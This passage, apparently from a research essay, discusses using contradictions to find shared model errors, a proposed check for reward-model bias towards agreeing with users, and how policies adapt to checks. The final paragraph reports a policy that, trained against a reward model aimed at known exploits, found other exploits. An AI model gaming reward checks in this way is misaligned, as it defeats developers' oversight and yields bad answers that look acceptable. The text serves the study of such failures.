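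Contradictions are the closest equivalent of overlapping atoms, because they prove that a model has made an error, even without a label. Gorbett and colleagues present two models with a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models accept both claims, they share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is true.

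The check misses pairs in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. In tests on five datasets, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, after a correction for their tendency to say yes. For judgements read from internal activations, the range was 5% to 77%. The check is least useful for the models that look most reliable, because training a model to be consistent may reduce its contradictions without reducing its mistakes.

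A similar check could detect a reward model's bias towards agreement. Developers would take a factual question and write two prompts, one from a user who believes the answer is yes and one from a user who believes it is no. If the reward model gives the higher score to the agreeing response both times, it is wrong at least once. The check would work on familiar responses, where epistemic uncertainty is low.

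A policy can adapt to the checks that developers set, whereas atoms in a simulation do not. If developers subtract reward whenever a check fails, training favours responses that pass the check, including bad ones. In the counselling experiment, a policy trained against a reward model that targeted known exploits mostly found other exploits. Developers can weaken this effect by keeping some checks out of the reward and using them only to halt training. Those checks then influence the policy only through the developers' decisions about when to stop and which checkpoint to restore.
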